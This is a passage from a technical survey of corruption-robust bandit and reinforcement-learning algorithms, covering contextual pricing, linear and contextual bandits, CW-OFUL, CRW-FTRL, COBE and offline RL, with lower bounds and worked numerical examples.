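When the attacker is weaker, not knowing the budget adds much less regret, but it can still add some. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies an attacker that must decide whether to corrupt a round before the seller draws its price, but can still base the false feedback on that price. C is the number of corrupted rounds.

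With d product features and T rounds, the algorithm has regret of order Cd + d² log T when the seller knows the corruption budget C. When the seller doesn't know C, the bound gains a term of order d log² T. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and log² T is about 191. The seller checks at random times, so the attacker must choose which rounds to corrupt without knowing when a check will happen. The algorithm is far from practical, though, because its worst-case computing time per round grows roughly like T^d.

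Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that the extra logarithm is necessary if the guarantee must hold with probability 1 − 1/T. Without C as an input, no algorithm can then guarantee regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. This is true even with a single product and an attacker that chooses all the rounds it will corrupt before the game begins.

The proof again compares valuations of 0.5 and 1. It divides the game into stretches, where a stretch that begins after round s lasts 9s rounds and ends at round 10s. When the valuation is 1, the attacker corrupts all s earlier rounds and another s rounds chosen at random within the stretch. In a corrupted round, the attacker reports a sale only if the price is at most 0.5, as if the buyer's valuation were 0.5.

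The seller can discover the deception by charging more than 0.5 in a round the attacker has left alone. About one round in nine of the stretch is corrupted, so n such tests all land on corrupted rounds with probability of roughly 1/9ⁿ. If they do, the seller keeps its prices low for the whole stretch and loses about 4.5s, against a budget of 2s. (Longer stretches make this ratio as large as the proof needs.)

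To keep the chance of failure below one in a million, the seller needs about seven tests. In general, it needs order log T tests in each of order log T stretches. If the valuation is 0.5, each test loses 0.5, so the total regret is of order log² T. A seller that knew the budget C could adjust its tests to it, and the two worlds would no longer have to look the same.

### Exploration that costs nothing

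All these lower bounds need a learner that avoids informative choices because they are expensive. Sometimes the environment supplies the information anyway. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* considers a learner that sees a fresh description of every option in each round, with enough random variation that even the apparently best choices reveal all the unknown parameters. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest estimated reward, then has regret of order

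(√(dT) + C log T)/λ,

up to logarithms in the first term, where λ measures how varied the descriptions are.

The greedy algorithm does not need to know the budget C. After t rounds, the attacker can shift its estimates by at most about C/(λt), because uncorrupted feedback keeps arriving, and these errors add up to order C log T/λ. In the paper's simulations with 25 options and a budget of 50, regret under the strongest attack was still growing linearly after 5,000 rounds when the descriptions did not vary, but had almost stopped growing when they varied enough.

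### Paying for trusted feedback

A platform without such free information may be able to pay for some, for example by phoning a customer to confirm a rating or by matching a click against a purchase. Rangi and colleagues study a learner that can pay to see the true reward in selected rounds.

"Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification" shows that order log T verified rewards are enough to restore regret of order log T against a strong adversary, however much it corrupts the feedback. One of the paper's algorithms modifies explore-then-commit, which plays every arm for a while and then stays with the best, and another, Secure-UCB, modifies UCB. Verification helps because a learner that compares arms using only verified rewards can ignore the attacker. With a gap Δ of 0.5 and a million rounds, log T/Δ² is about 55 verified rewards per arm.

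Rangi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs order log T verifications to recover that regret. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace every unverified reward with zero, so that these rewards carry no information about the arms. The algorithm must then distinguish the arms using only verified rewards, which takes as many observations as in an ordinary bandit.

If the platform can verify at most B rewards, the Secure-BARBAR algorithm has regret of order min(C, T/√B) against a weak adversary, ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. The T/√B term comes from sampling error, since B true rewards determine a mean to within about 1/√B. With 10,000 verifications, the error is about 0.01, which can add up to a loss of 10,000 over a million rounds. Verification therefore improves the guarantee here only if C is above 10,000. Regret can then fall below the Ω(C) lower bound,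 which assumes that the learner cannot verify rewards.

The two results are consistent because the logarithmic result depends on the gap Δ. If the best arm leads by 0.01, log T/Δ² rises from 55 to about 138,000 verified rewards per arm.

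## Linear and contextual bandits

When arms have unrelated rewards, the damage from a strong adversary grows with the number of arms, K. A news site with a thousand articles would suffer heavy damage, and most of the articles would be stale before the site had learned each one's click rate separately. The site can learn faster by describing each article with a few numbers, such as how well its topic matches the reader's interests and how recent it is, and learning how much each number matters.

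In a linear bandit, each arm has a known vector x of d features. Its mean reward is the inner product of x with an unknown vector θ, which is the same for all arms. For example, if the arms are articles, θ is (0.3, 0.2) and one article's features are (0.8, 0.5), then its click rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 34%. Because the articles share θ, each click on one gives information about the others. Without an attacker, the best regret for a fixed set of K arms over T rounds is about √(dT log K). With ten features, a thousand articles and a million rounds, this is about 8,300, compared with 31,600 for √(KT).

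In the contextual version, the available feature vectors change every round because readers differ and new articles keep arriving. Regret is then the learner's shortfall relative to choosing the best available article for each reader, and its usual rate is d√T, or 10,000 in the example.

Sharing information also has a disadvantage. A false click on one article now shifts the learner's estimates for all articles with similar features.

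### The loss that grows with d

An ordinary bandit with d arms is a special case of a linear bandit in which each arm has a feature vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are orthogonal, so playing one arm reveals nothing about the others. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses this case to prove that a strong adversary can force regret of order dC, even if the learner knows C.

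The earlier argument about hiding one arm among ten applies here, with d in place of K. The attacker disguises the good arm until its budget runs out, so the learner has to test the d arms one by one.

With ten features and C = 100, dC is 1,000, and the best algorithms below have corruption terms of this order regardless of how many articles the site has. For a thousand unrelated arms, KC would be 100,000.

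### Robust phased elimination

The same paper's algorithm for a known C, robust phased elimination, extends arm elimination with widened intervals to linear rewards. Its phases roughly double in length.

At the start of a phase, the learner decides how often to play each remaining arm. It uses an experimental design, a set of proportions that makes the least certain prediction as accurate as possible. A classical theorem guarantees proportions that let the learner predict every arm's reward from m plays with a variance of at most d/m, even for arms it never plays. The algorithm allows twice that variance so that it needs to play only slightly more than order d different arms, and it sets a minimum number of plays for each of them.

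At the end of the phase, the learner estimates θ from that phase's rewards alone. It then discards every arm whose predicted reward is below the highest by more than a threshold, which allows for noise of order √(d/m) and corruption of order d^(3/2)C/m.

The second allowance comes from two effects. Each arm in the design gets at least about m/d plays, so the attacker can shift its average reward by up to dC/m. The regression can then multiply these errors by about √d when it predicts the rewards of other arms. Each phase has order m rounds, so corruption adds order d^(3/2)C to the regret in each of about log T phases.

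This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √d, and the constants are large. With ten features, C = 100 and a million rounds, the corruption term in the proof is about 430 million, but regret cannot exceed two million when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The paper's simulations used much smaller thresholds.

This method has a more basic problem on a news site, because the learner must play the same arms many times within a phase, which it cannot do if the articles and readers keep changing.

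### Weighting observations by uncertainty

The standard algorithm for changing arms is OFUL, a linear form of UCB. It estimates θ by regression and shows the article with the highest value of

predicted reward + β × u(x).

Here u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) is the learner's uncertainty about articles with features x, and β sets the size of the bonus. The matrix Σ summarises the feature vectors of the articles shown so far. For orthogonal arms, u is about 1/√n for an arm played n times, as in UCB.

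Without corruption, β needs to be of order √d. An attacker can push the estimate further from θ, and the obvious response is to add C to β. Regret is at most about β times the sum of u over all rounds, which is of order √(dT), so the larger β adds C√(dT) to the regret bound, or 316,000 in the example. Earlier algorithms had this kind of bound, in which C multiplies √T.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) avoids the multiplication by changing the regression. Its algorithm, CW-OFUL, repeats three steps.

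1. Estimate θ by regression, counting each past reward according to its weight.
2. Show the article with the highest predicted reward plus β × u(x).
3. Store the new reward with weight min{1, α/u(x)}, where α is a small threshold.

Many similar observations already constrain the estimate for a familiar kind of article, so one more reward has little influence. An attacker gains most by corrupting a reward from an unfamiliar kind, which may determine the estimate almost alone. Zuo's attack on UCB exploited this by altering only the rewards from the first play or two of each arm.

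Suppose the attacker changes the reward from an arm's first play by 1. With ordinary regression and typical regularization, the arm's estimated reward shifts by 0.5. With ten features and C = 100, CW-OFUL sets α to √d/C, or about 0.032, and gives the first reward that weight, so the estimate shifts by only 0.031. For orthogonal arms, later rewards gain weight gradually and reach full weight after about 2,000 plays of that arm.

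The weights depend on the features and never on the rewards, so the learner does not have to work out which clicks are false.

### How the weights give d√T + dC

A corruption of size c in a round with weight w can shift the estimate of θ by at most c × w × u, measured on the scale that β uses. The rule in step 3 keeps w × u at or below α. Together, the corruptions can therefore shift the estimate by at most αC, which equals √d for this choice of α. Ordinary noise already requires a β of order √d, so β stays of that order for any C.

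The weighted squared uncertainties, w × u², sum to at most order d over the whole game, ignoring logarithms. For example, with d orthogonal arms and full weights, the terms for each arm are roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These add up to about log T per arm, or d log T in total.

In rounds with full weight, the squares of u sum to order d, so u sums to at most √(dT). Multiplying by β gives d√T. In the remaining rounds, w = α/u, so w × u² = α × u. The sum of u over these rounds is therefore at most d/α, or √d × C, and multiplying by β gives dC.

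The bound d√T + dC matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. In the example, it is 10,000 + 1,000. If the best article always leads by at least Δ, He and colleagues also obtain a bound of d²/Δ + dC.

With C = 0, every weight is 1 and CW-OFUL becomes OFUL. A learner that prepares for a larger C gives early observations less weight, so it learns more slowly even when nobody attacks. If C is unknown and the learner guesses √T, the added regret is at most of the same order as the regret without corruption, but the limits from the previous section still apply to corruption budgets larger than √T.

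### What happens in simulations

*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) simulates an earlier robust algorithm that also weights its observations and does not need to know C. This algorithm too did worse without an attacker, with higher regret than OFUL. With corruption budgets of 180 or more, it did much better than the non-robust algorithms and slightly worse than a version that knew C.

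Ordinary algorithms do not always need this protection. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* reports an experiment on MovieLens data in which a user was offered 30 randomly chosen films in each of 20,000 rounds and the attacker had a budget of 150. A greedy algorithm, Thompson sampling and LinUCB (a close relative of OFUL) all recovered from the attacks. The varied films probably supplied enough information without deliberate exploration, although the paper notes that stronger attacks might have caused linear regret.

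### When the attacker must commit first

Corruption can also represent model error. If click rates differ from the linear formula by up to 0.01, the errors over a million rounds are equivalent to C = 10,000, even without an attacker. With d = 10, CW-OFUL's corruption term is dC, or 100,000. The best possible rate for this kind of error is √d × C, or about 32,000. He et al. left open whether one algorithm could achieve both rates.

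Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that can do so when the set of arms is fixed. If C counts only changes to the arms played and C∞ the largest change in each round, the best regret is

d√T + min{dC, √d × C∞},

up to logarithms. The learner chooses which of the two corruption terms to use when it sets its elimination threshold.

Suppose the attacker plans to lower one article's reward by 0.5 in each of 1,000 rounds, so C∞ is 500. With ten features (d = 10), √d × C∞ is about 1,600. If the learner shows the article in 100 of those rounds, C is 50 and dC is 500. If it shows the article in all of them, C is 500 and dC is 5,000. The guarantee based on C is better when the learner shows the article in less than about 32% of the attacked rounds.

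The algorithm is another form of phased elimination. Earlier versions used the experimental design to fix how many times to play each arm. This one draws an arm at random from the design in every round, so the attacker cannot predict the next play.

Random draws help because observations differ in how much they affect a prediction. In a phase of m rounds, one unit of corruption on the most influential observation can shift an arm's predicted reward by up to d/m, but the average shift over the random draws is at most √d/m. Only a strong adversary can wait for an influential draw. For orthogonal arms, the average shift is 1/m, which is why BARBAT and Tsallis-INF could achieve order C against a weak adversary.

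Robust phased elimination and CW-OFUL choose their arms deterministically. They therefore cannot achieve the √d × C∞ rate.

### When rewards and feedback are both adversarial

In an adversarial linear bandit, θ may change every round, as when readers' interests shift, and an adversary may choose it using the history so far. A separate budget C still limits the false feedback. The learner cannot treat this corruption as another change in θ, because a change in θ affects all arms according to their features, while an attacker can alter one arm's reward alone.

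Liu and colleagues achieved regret of d√T + √d × C∞ against a weak adversary, the same rate as for a fixed θ. Against a strong adversary, their regret was √(d³T) + dC. With ten features (d = 10) and a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), the first term rises from 10,000 against the weak adversary to about 31,600 against the strong one.

Di and Gu remove the extra √d with an algorithm called CRW-FTRL. Its regret is √(dT log K) + dC for K arms and d√T + dC for a general bounded set of arms, up to logarithmic factors. They report that two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy, while they formulated the problem and audited the proofs.

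Algorithms for adversarial rewards use the one reward they observe to update their estimates for all arms. In the usual linear estimator, the size of each update depends on both the arm being estimated and the arm drawn. As with Exp3, a strong adversary can therefore wait for rare draws, when the estimator magnifies its changes to the reward.

Di and Gu give each arm a radius, a number that is at least 1 and never decreases. They divide each update by the radius of the drawn arm and adjust the rest of the estimator to keep it correct on average. They choose the radii so that one unit of corruption can shift an arm's estimate by at most three times that arm's radius, whichever arm the learner drew. Over the whole game, an attacker with total corruption C can therefore shift the estimate by at most 3C times the arm's final radius.

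The learner can offset that damage by giving each arm a bonus proportional to its radius. ExpRb used a similar bonus for unrelated arms. When arms are unrelated, an arm's radius must be at least 1/p for every probability p with which the learner has drawn it, so the radius plays the same role as 1/q in ExpRb.

Large radii would make the bonuses add too much regret. CRW-FTRL derives all K radii from a single (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix, which it chooses together with the arms' probabilities. This limits the total regret from the bonuses to order dC log T, regardless of K.

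| Algorithm | Arms | True rewards | Attacker | Regret | Ten features, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust phased elimination | fixed | fixed θ | strong | √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)C | 11,500 |
| CW-OFUL | changing | fixed θ | strong | d√T + dC | 11,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, random draws | fixed | fixed θ | weak | d√T + √d × C∞ | 10,300 |
| Liu and colleagues, adversarial rewards | fixed | changing θ | strong | √(d³T) + dC | 32,600 |
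| CRW-FTRL | fixed | changing θ | strong | √(dT log K) + dC | 9,300 |

The last column assumes a million rounds, a thousand arms where K matters, and C∞ = 100 for the weak adversary. It ignores constants and logarithms, which matter a lot here. For example, with a 1% chance of failure, Di and Gu's theorem gives a bound of about 2.1 million for CRW-FTRL, slightly more than the largest possible regret of two million.

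The algorithm is also hard to run. In every round, the learner must jointly optimise the probabilities and the matrix, and Di and Gu leave open how to do this efficiently with a guarantee. They replace a continuous set of arms with a fine grid. With ten features and a million rounds, their bound on the grid's size is about 10⁶³ points. It remains open whether any algorithm can achieve d√T + dC regret on continuous sets of arms in reasonable computing time.

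### Click rates that follow a curve

A linear formula can predict a click rate below 0% or above 100%. A generalised linear bandit avoids this by passing the inner product through a curve, such as the S-shaped logistic function. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in the inner product barely changes the click rate, so small changes to the feedback can change the estimate of θ a lot.

The curvature constant κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope the learner may encounter. The logistic curve has a slope of p(1 − p) at a click rate of p, so if rates can be as low as 1%, κ is about 100. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* extends the weighting in CW-OFUL to such curves and obtains a corruption term of order d(1 + κ)C. With d = 10 features and C = 100, this is about 100,000. The paper's lower bound for all algorithms is of order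 dC, or about 1,000 in this example.

The paper also uses a two-armed example to show that its own algorithm can incur regret of order κC. Suppose one ad has a click rate of 50% and the other 1%. The attacker erases every click on the worse ad, so erasing 100 clicks covers about 10,000 showings. This makes the worse ad look even worse, which should help the learner.

The missing clicks push the estimate onto a flatter part of the curve, where the algorithm treats each observation as less informative. Its uncertainty about the bad ad then shrinks so slowly that the optimistic bonus makes it keep showing the ad. If this continued for all 10,000 showings, the platform would lose about 4,900 clicks. The argument depends on how this algorithm updates its estimates. It is still unknown whether another algorithm could reduce the corruption term to dC.

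The weights must also account for differences in precision. A platform may report one average click rate for 10,000 showings, and standard statistical weighting would give that report 10,000 times the weight of a single showing. This is sensible for honest data but would give a forged report enormous influence. The algorithm therefore caps each report's weight according to how unfamiliar the ad is, regardless of how precise the report appears.

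When noise is heavy-tailed, uncorrupted rewards can include extreme values that look like attacks. According to the same paper, an algorithm by Yu and colleagues (2025) requires only that the noise have finite variance. It uses Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence than ordinary least squares does. For linear rewards, the corruption term in its regret bound is still of order dC.

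## Reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards and transitions

In reinforcement learning, an action brings a reward and also determines what the learner faces next, whereas in a bandit the learner's choice has no effect on the options in the next round. For example, a delivery van that takes the wrong road at one junction arrives at a different junction, with different roads to choose from. An attacker can therefore falsify where an action leads as well as its reward.

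### Episodes, states and policies

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. Suppose a van makes a million trips (the episodes) through a town with S = 20 junctions (the states). On each trip it chooses a road H = 5 times, from the A = 3 roads (the actions) at each junction. Each choice gives a reward and takes the van to a new junction, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current junction and the chosen road. The learner does not know these probabilities.

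A policy specifies which road to take at every junction at every step, and its value is the average total reward of a trip that follows it. The learner picks a policy for each trip. The learner's regret over T trips is the best policy's value minus the value of the policy it picked, summed over all T trips. Regret is computed on the uncorrupted process unless stated otherwise.

The van has 3¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the learner cannot try them one by one. The learner records what happens at each junction and uses each record to help evaluate every policy that passes through that junction. Without an attacker, the best regret is then about √(SAT), or 7,700, ignoring logarithms and factors of H.

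The learner finds a good policy by working backwards from the last step. It estimates an action's value as the average reward plus the average value of the states the action leads to. An error in the value of a late state therefore carries over to every earlier action that might lead there.

### What a false transition does

Suppose the fastest route crosses a bridge, and the attacker uses a false road sign to divert the van whenever it heads there. The van's rewards are all genuine, but the learner concludes that the road does not lead to the bridge and collects no data about which road to take on the other side.

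A false transition can make the learner lose all the remaining reward in an episode, while a false reward distorts only one step. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure transition corruption, Cᵖ, separately from reward corruption, Cʳ. When their algorithm evaluates a policy from F simulated episodes of H steps each, corruption adds an error of up to (HCᵖ + Cʳ)/F. With 1,000 simulated episodes of five steps, ten units of reward corruption can shift the estimate by 0.01, and ten units of transition corruption can shift it by 0.05.

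False rewards alone are much easier to handle than corrupted transitions. As long as the transitions stay fixed, learners can achieve regret of order √T on any sequence of rewards, as Exp3 does for bandits.

### The loss that no learner can avoid

The Ω(C) bound for bandits becomes Ω(CH) in episodic reinforcement learning. Suppose the van passes the same five junctions whatever it does, so each trip is five separate bandit problems (H = 5). At each junction, one road gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In C trips, the attacker makes every road appear to give 0. The learner loses half a unit per junction on average in each of these trips, or CH/2 in total. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, use the same idea to show that a loss of order CH is unavoidable when C counts corrupted episodes.

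If the attacker can change the transitions in every episode, the unavoidable loss can grow exponentially with H. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proved this for two actions, and *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) extended the proof to any number of actions.

The example works like a combination lock. The learner makes ten choices between two actions, and one secret sequence of these choices gives a slightly better chance of a reward at the end. There are two states. The learner starts in the good one, stays there as long as it follows the sequence, and moves to the bad one for the rest of the episode after its first mistake.

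The attacker swaps the names of the states at random at every step of every episode, so the learner cannot tell whether it has already made a mistake. If the names stayed fixed, the learner could soon work out which actions lead to which final state and compare the rewards there. With the names swapped, it can only test whole sequences of actions, so ten steps give a bandit problem with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arms. Over a million episodes, the √(KT) rate is about 32,000. With twenty steps there are over a million arms, and the lower bound is of order T. The same policy is best in every episode, so the difficulty does not come from changes in the best policy.

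In general, the best possible regret for this problem is of order √(AᴴST), up to logarithms. The exponential factor disappears if the learner sees the full transition probabilities after each episode. However, Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a proof from *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) that even then, no computationally efficient algorithm can achieve sublinear regret.

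The benchmark can also add to the difficulty. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) compares the learner with policies that can use everything that has happened so far in the episode. If an opponent picks a random bit at each step and the learner earns 1 for guessing the last bit correctly, there is nothing to learn, and any learner earns ½ on average. But with 22 steps and a million episodes, most sequences of the first 21 bits occur only once, so a policy chosen in hindsight can use them to look up the last bit. That policy earns at least ¾ per episode, so the learner's regret is at least 250,000.

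Real systems may have only a few weak points, such as one vulnerable router in a network. For this case, Schlisselberg and colleagues give algorithms whose regret grows as √T and is exponential only in the number of steps the attacker controls. If the learner doesn't know which steps those are, the rate rises to T^(2/3). The defences below are instead designed for an attacker who can strike anywhere but whose total change, C, is limited. Their guarantees become useless if the attacker completely controls even one step in every episode, because C is then of order T.

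### Layers that switch in the middle of an episode

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues gave the first sublinear regret guarantee for corrupted transitions when the learner observes only its own trajectories. Their weak adversary sees the learner's probabilities over policies, then decides whether to replace the whole decision process for that episode.

The paper starts from the layered race for bandits, in which slow layers receive little corruption and override fast ones. Each layer runs arm elimination, which does not transfer well to reinforcement learning. If the learner picks at random among the remaining actions, it follows a particular ten-step path with two choices per step only once in 1,024 episodes on average. The paper proves that the regret of plain elimination can be exponential in the episode length H.

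Each layer therefore runs a version of UCBVI, which works backwards through the steps and adds UCB's bonuses to each action's estimated value. A slow layer also gives the next faster one a list of the actions that might still be best in each state, and the faster layer must choose from that list.

The layers can also visit different junctions. If the slow layer never reaches a junction that the fast layer visits, it cannot correct the fast layer's mistakes there. To solve this, the algorithm sometimes switches to a slower layer partway through a trip, so the slower layer takes over at a junction that the fast layer chose. It assigns the trip's data to the last layer used.

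When the learner doesn't know C, its regret is of order C√T + C², ignoring the dependence on S, A and H. As in the original race, C multiplies the clean regret of order √T.

### Treating every policy as an arm

Chen and colleagues made corruption an added term in the regret bound by applying BARBAR to policies instead of arms. BARBAR never discards an arm for good, so a good policy can recover from an early attack. Running every policy separately would take far too long, so the learner stores each observed transition and reward and combines these records to simulate trips under other policies. It makes real trips only when it runs out of suitable records. The number of trips needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and for the van that logarithm is about 110.

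The learner restarts the current epoch if the simulations need many more real episodes than expected, because this probably means someone has changed the transitions. An attacker can exploit this rule by corrupting one epoch without detection and then forcing the next one to restart repeatedly. During these restarts, the learner keeps choosing policies based on the false estimates from the corrupted epoch, so its loss can grow with the square of the corruption.

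Against a weak adversary, the first algorithm has regret of order √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ), or less if the best policy is better than the rest by a clear margin. The corruption term is linear in Cʳ when the attacker changes only rewards. Against a strong adversary, a second algorithm has regret of order √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)². No learner that has √T regret without corruption and does not know the budget can improve on the exponent 2, because a bandit is a one-step decision process, so the bandit lower bound applies. Neither algorithm is practical, because both must go through an enormous list of policies.

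### Adapting to an unknown budget

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removed the squared dependence on the corruption budget from the regret bound for a weak adversary. Its algorithm, COBE, is also efficient when the numbers of states and actions are finite. COBE runs several copies of an algorithm that needs to know the budget.

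For the van, this base algorithm is UCBVI with larger bonuses. After n visits to a junction and road, the bonus is of order

H√(log T/n) + H²G/n,

where G is the assumed number of corrupted episodes. The second term plays the same role as the wider intervals in SE-WR. If the true corruption is at most G, the regret is of order √(SAT) + SAG, plus a term that does not grow with T, again ignoring logarithms and factors of H.

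COBE then works as follows. The numbers are for a million episodes and ignore S, A and H.

1. Set the smallest assumed budget to about √T, here 1,024.
2. Start one copy of the base algorithm for each of the budgets 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, up to the largest possible total.
3. In each episode, pick the first copy with probability of about 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. The chosen copy selects the policy and learns from the result.
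4. After each episode, divide every copy's total reward by its probability, to estimate what it would have earned by running all the time.
5. If a copy with a smaller assumed budget has fallen behind one with a larger budget by more than its guarantee and chance allow, stop. Drop the smallest budget and restart from step 2 with fresh copies.

The probabilities in step 3 prevent the cautious copies from learning too slowly. One episode in eight uses the copy that assumes a budget of 4,096, so that copy encounters only about 512 units of corruption on average. The first copy also encounters about 512 on average, which is half of 1,024. Every copy can therefore set G only a little above 512.

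Suppose the true corruption is 3,000. The first two copies may choose bad policies because they can encounter more corruption than they allow for. The third copy's guarantee still holds, so its estimated total stays close to what the best policy would earn. The test in step 5 limits how far the first two can fall behind before the test fails. With high probability, the test never fails while the smallest assumed budget is at least the true corruption, so COBE restarts at most twice. The total regret is of order √T + C. Wei and colleagues note that this matches a lower bound by Wu and colleagues (2021).

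This is consistent with the earlier result that such a bound is impossible when the budget is unknown, because that result assumes a strong adversary, which could save all 3,000 units for the third copy's episodes.

If the best policy's expected reward is at least Δ higher than every other policy's, an extended version of COBE replaces the √T in the regret bound with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller. It finds the policy that the first copy uses most often, then tests it against a robust learner that may use any other policy.

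### Rewards with no fixed pattern

Wei and colleagues assume that the uncorrupted rewards have fixed averages. If customers' needs change all the time, every change counts as corruption, so C can grow in proportion to T even without an attacker. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) allows any sequence of losses and counts only changes to the transitions, measured by Cᵖ. The adversary knows the algorithm but must plan every episode before the first one begins. The regret is of order √T + Cᵖ, measured on the losses and transitions that actually occurred.

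Like Exp3, the algorithm estimates losses by dividing each observed loss by a probability, here an upper estimate u of the chance of visiting a junction. If the attacker changes an episode's transitions by c, the estimate can be wrong by up to c/u. A bonus of that size would cancel the error, but the learner does not know c.

The algorithm knows that c is at most 2H in any one episode. It groups episodes with similar values of u, gives the largest possible bonus to the first Cᵖ/(2H) episodes in each group, and gives none after that. With H = 5 and Cᵖ = 100, the first ten episodes in each group get the bonus. The attack may come much later, but the proof requires only that the totals match. The bonuses add at most order Cᵖ log T to the regret for each junction.

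This version needs to know Cᵖ, but a master algorithm that chooses among guesses of Cᵖ removes that requirement. The constants remain a serious weakness. Corruption enters the theorem as CᵖHS⁴A, so with 20 junctions and three roads, one unit of corruption adds 2.4 million to the bound before a logarithmic factor, while the van's regret over a million trips cannot exceed five million.

When the losses have fixed averages before corruption, Jin and colleagues improve the bound to U + √(UCᴸ) + Cᵖ, where U depends on the gaps and Cᴸ is the corruption of the losses. Zimmert and Seldin had proved a bound with a similar square-root term for Tsallis-INF in bandits.

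Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, proved a regret bound of the form U + √(UC) for policy optimisation, which runs a separate bandit algorithm at each state and is often faster than optimising over all the visit probabilities at once. The attacker can change only the losses. The transitions are fixed, but the learner has to estimate them. When losses follow no fixed distribution, the regret is smaller if they change little over time, but it still includes a term for learning the transitions, which Li and colleagues prove is unavoidable even if the losses never change.

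Unknown transitions make U much larger. With gaps of 0.1 and ignoring logarithms, U for the van is about 7.5 million, compared with about 10,000 with a similar algorithm that is given the transitions.

The same rate can hold when the learner must also respect limits, such as a fuel budget. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work in which such a learner keeps both its regret and its violations of the limits to order √T + C.

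### An attacker who sees each action

A strong adversary can wait until the learner takes a particular action before changing which state it leads to. Ye, He and colleagues (2024) obtain regret of order √T + C in this setting in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* by extending the uncertainty weighting of CW-OFUL. Because the adversary is strong, the learner needs a bound on C to achieve this regret.

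Earlier work by some of the same researchers applied the weights to algorithms that estimate values by regression with general, not just linear, classes of functions. The weights work there because the damage from a false observation is the size of the corruption multiplied by the learner's uncertainty. Ye and colleagues instead choose among candidate transition models by maximum likelihood, where the damage does not split as neatly into two factors. They recover the split by assuming that every candidate's probabilities are within a fixed ratio of the true ones. They then measure uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree about the next state, relative to their disagreement on past data.

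The corruption term is C × H × E. The eluder dimension E is roughly the length of the longest list of state–action pairs in which each pair can still add information beyond the earlier ones. If d features describe the transitions, the term matches a lower bound of order HdC. For the van without shared features, d = SA = 60 and H = 5, so HdC is 30,000 when C = 100. Part of the factor H probably arises because the budget applies to each of the five steps separately.

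The attacker in this model cannot send the van to a junction that the road could never reach, so the guarantee does not cover a hacked map that does so.

A similar weighting appears in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), where the attacker flips at most a known number of labels and the learner knows the transitions.

These papers define C differently, so its values are hard to compare. Suppose that in each of 1,000 trips, the attacker lowers a road's chance of leading to one junction from 20% to 10% and raises its chance of leading to another from 80% to 90%. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues count corrupted episodes, so their C is 1,000. Jin and colleagues add the two changes, which gives 0.2 per trip and a C of 200. Wei and colleagues multiply the 0.1 shift by H = 5, which gives 0.5 per trip and a C of 500. Ye and colleagues use the largest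 relative change, here one half, but count it only when the van takes that road. If it does so on 300 trips, their C is 150.

| Algorithm | Attacker | Regret | C = 100, a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with UCBVI | weak | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 |
| BARBAR on policies | weak | √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) | 11,100 |
| Elimination of policies | strong | √T + C² | 11,000 |
| COBE | weak | √T + C | 1,100 |
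| Jin and colleagues | weak, plans in advance | √T + Cᵖ | 1,100 |
| Ye and colleagues | strong, C known | √T + C | 1,100 |

The last column ignores constants, logarithms, S, A and H, and assumes that all the corruption is in the transitions.

### Learning from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to choose a policy from a fixed log of episodes. For example, a hospital may want to learn a treatment policy from old records without trying new treatments on patients. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the log can cause a loss that more data cannot remove.

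*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that this loss grows at least in proportion to dε, where d is the dimension of the problem. Without shared features, d is SA. The proof uses tree-shaped decision processes in which one state–action pair at the end of a branch sometimes gives a reward and the others never do.

Suppose there are 60 state-action pairs and the log contains 60,000 records, 1,000 for each pair. The special pair gives a reward with probability SAε/2, which is 30% when ε is 1%, so about 300 of its records show a reward. The attacker controls 600 records, enough to erase all of those rewards, and the learner then cannot tell which pair is special. Because the process stays at the end of the branch, a policy that misses the right action loses 0.3 at every remaining step. With ten times as much data, the attacker would also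 control ten times as many records.

The offline rate is the same as the online rate against a strong adversary, since a loss of order HdC over T episodes is HdC/T per episode, or Hdε if C = εT. An online learner can recover if the attacks stop because it can try an action again, while an offline learner cannot add new records to its log.

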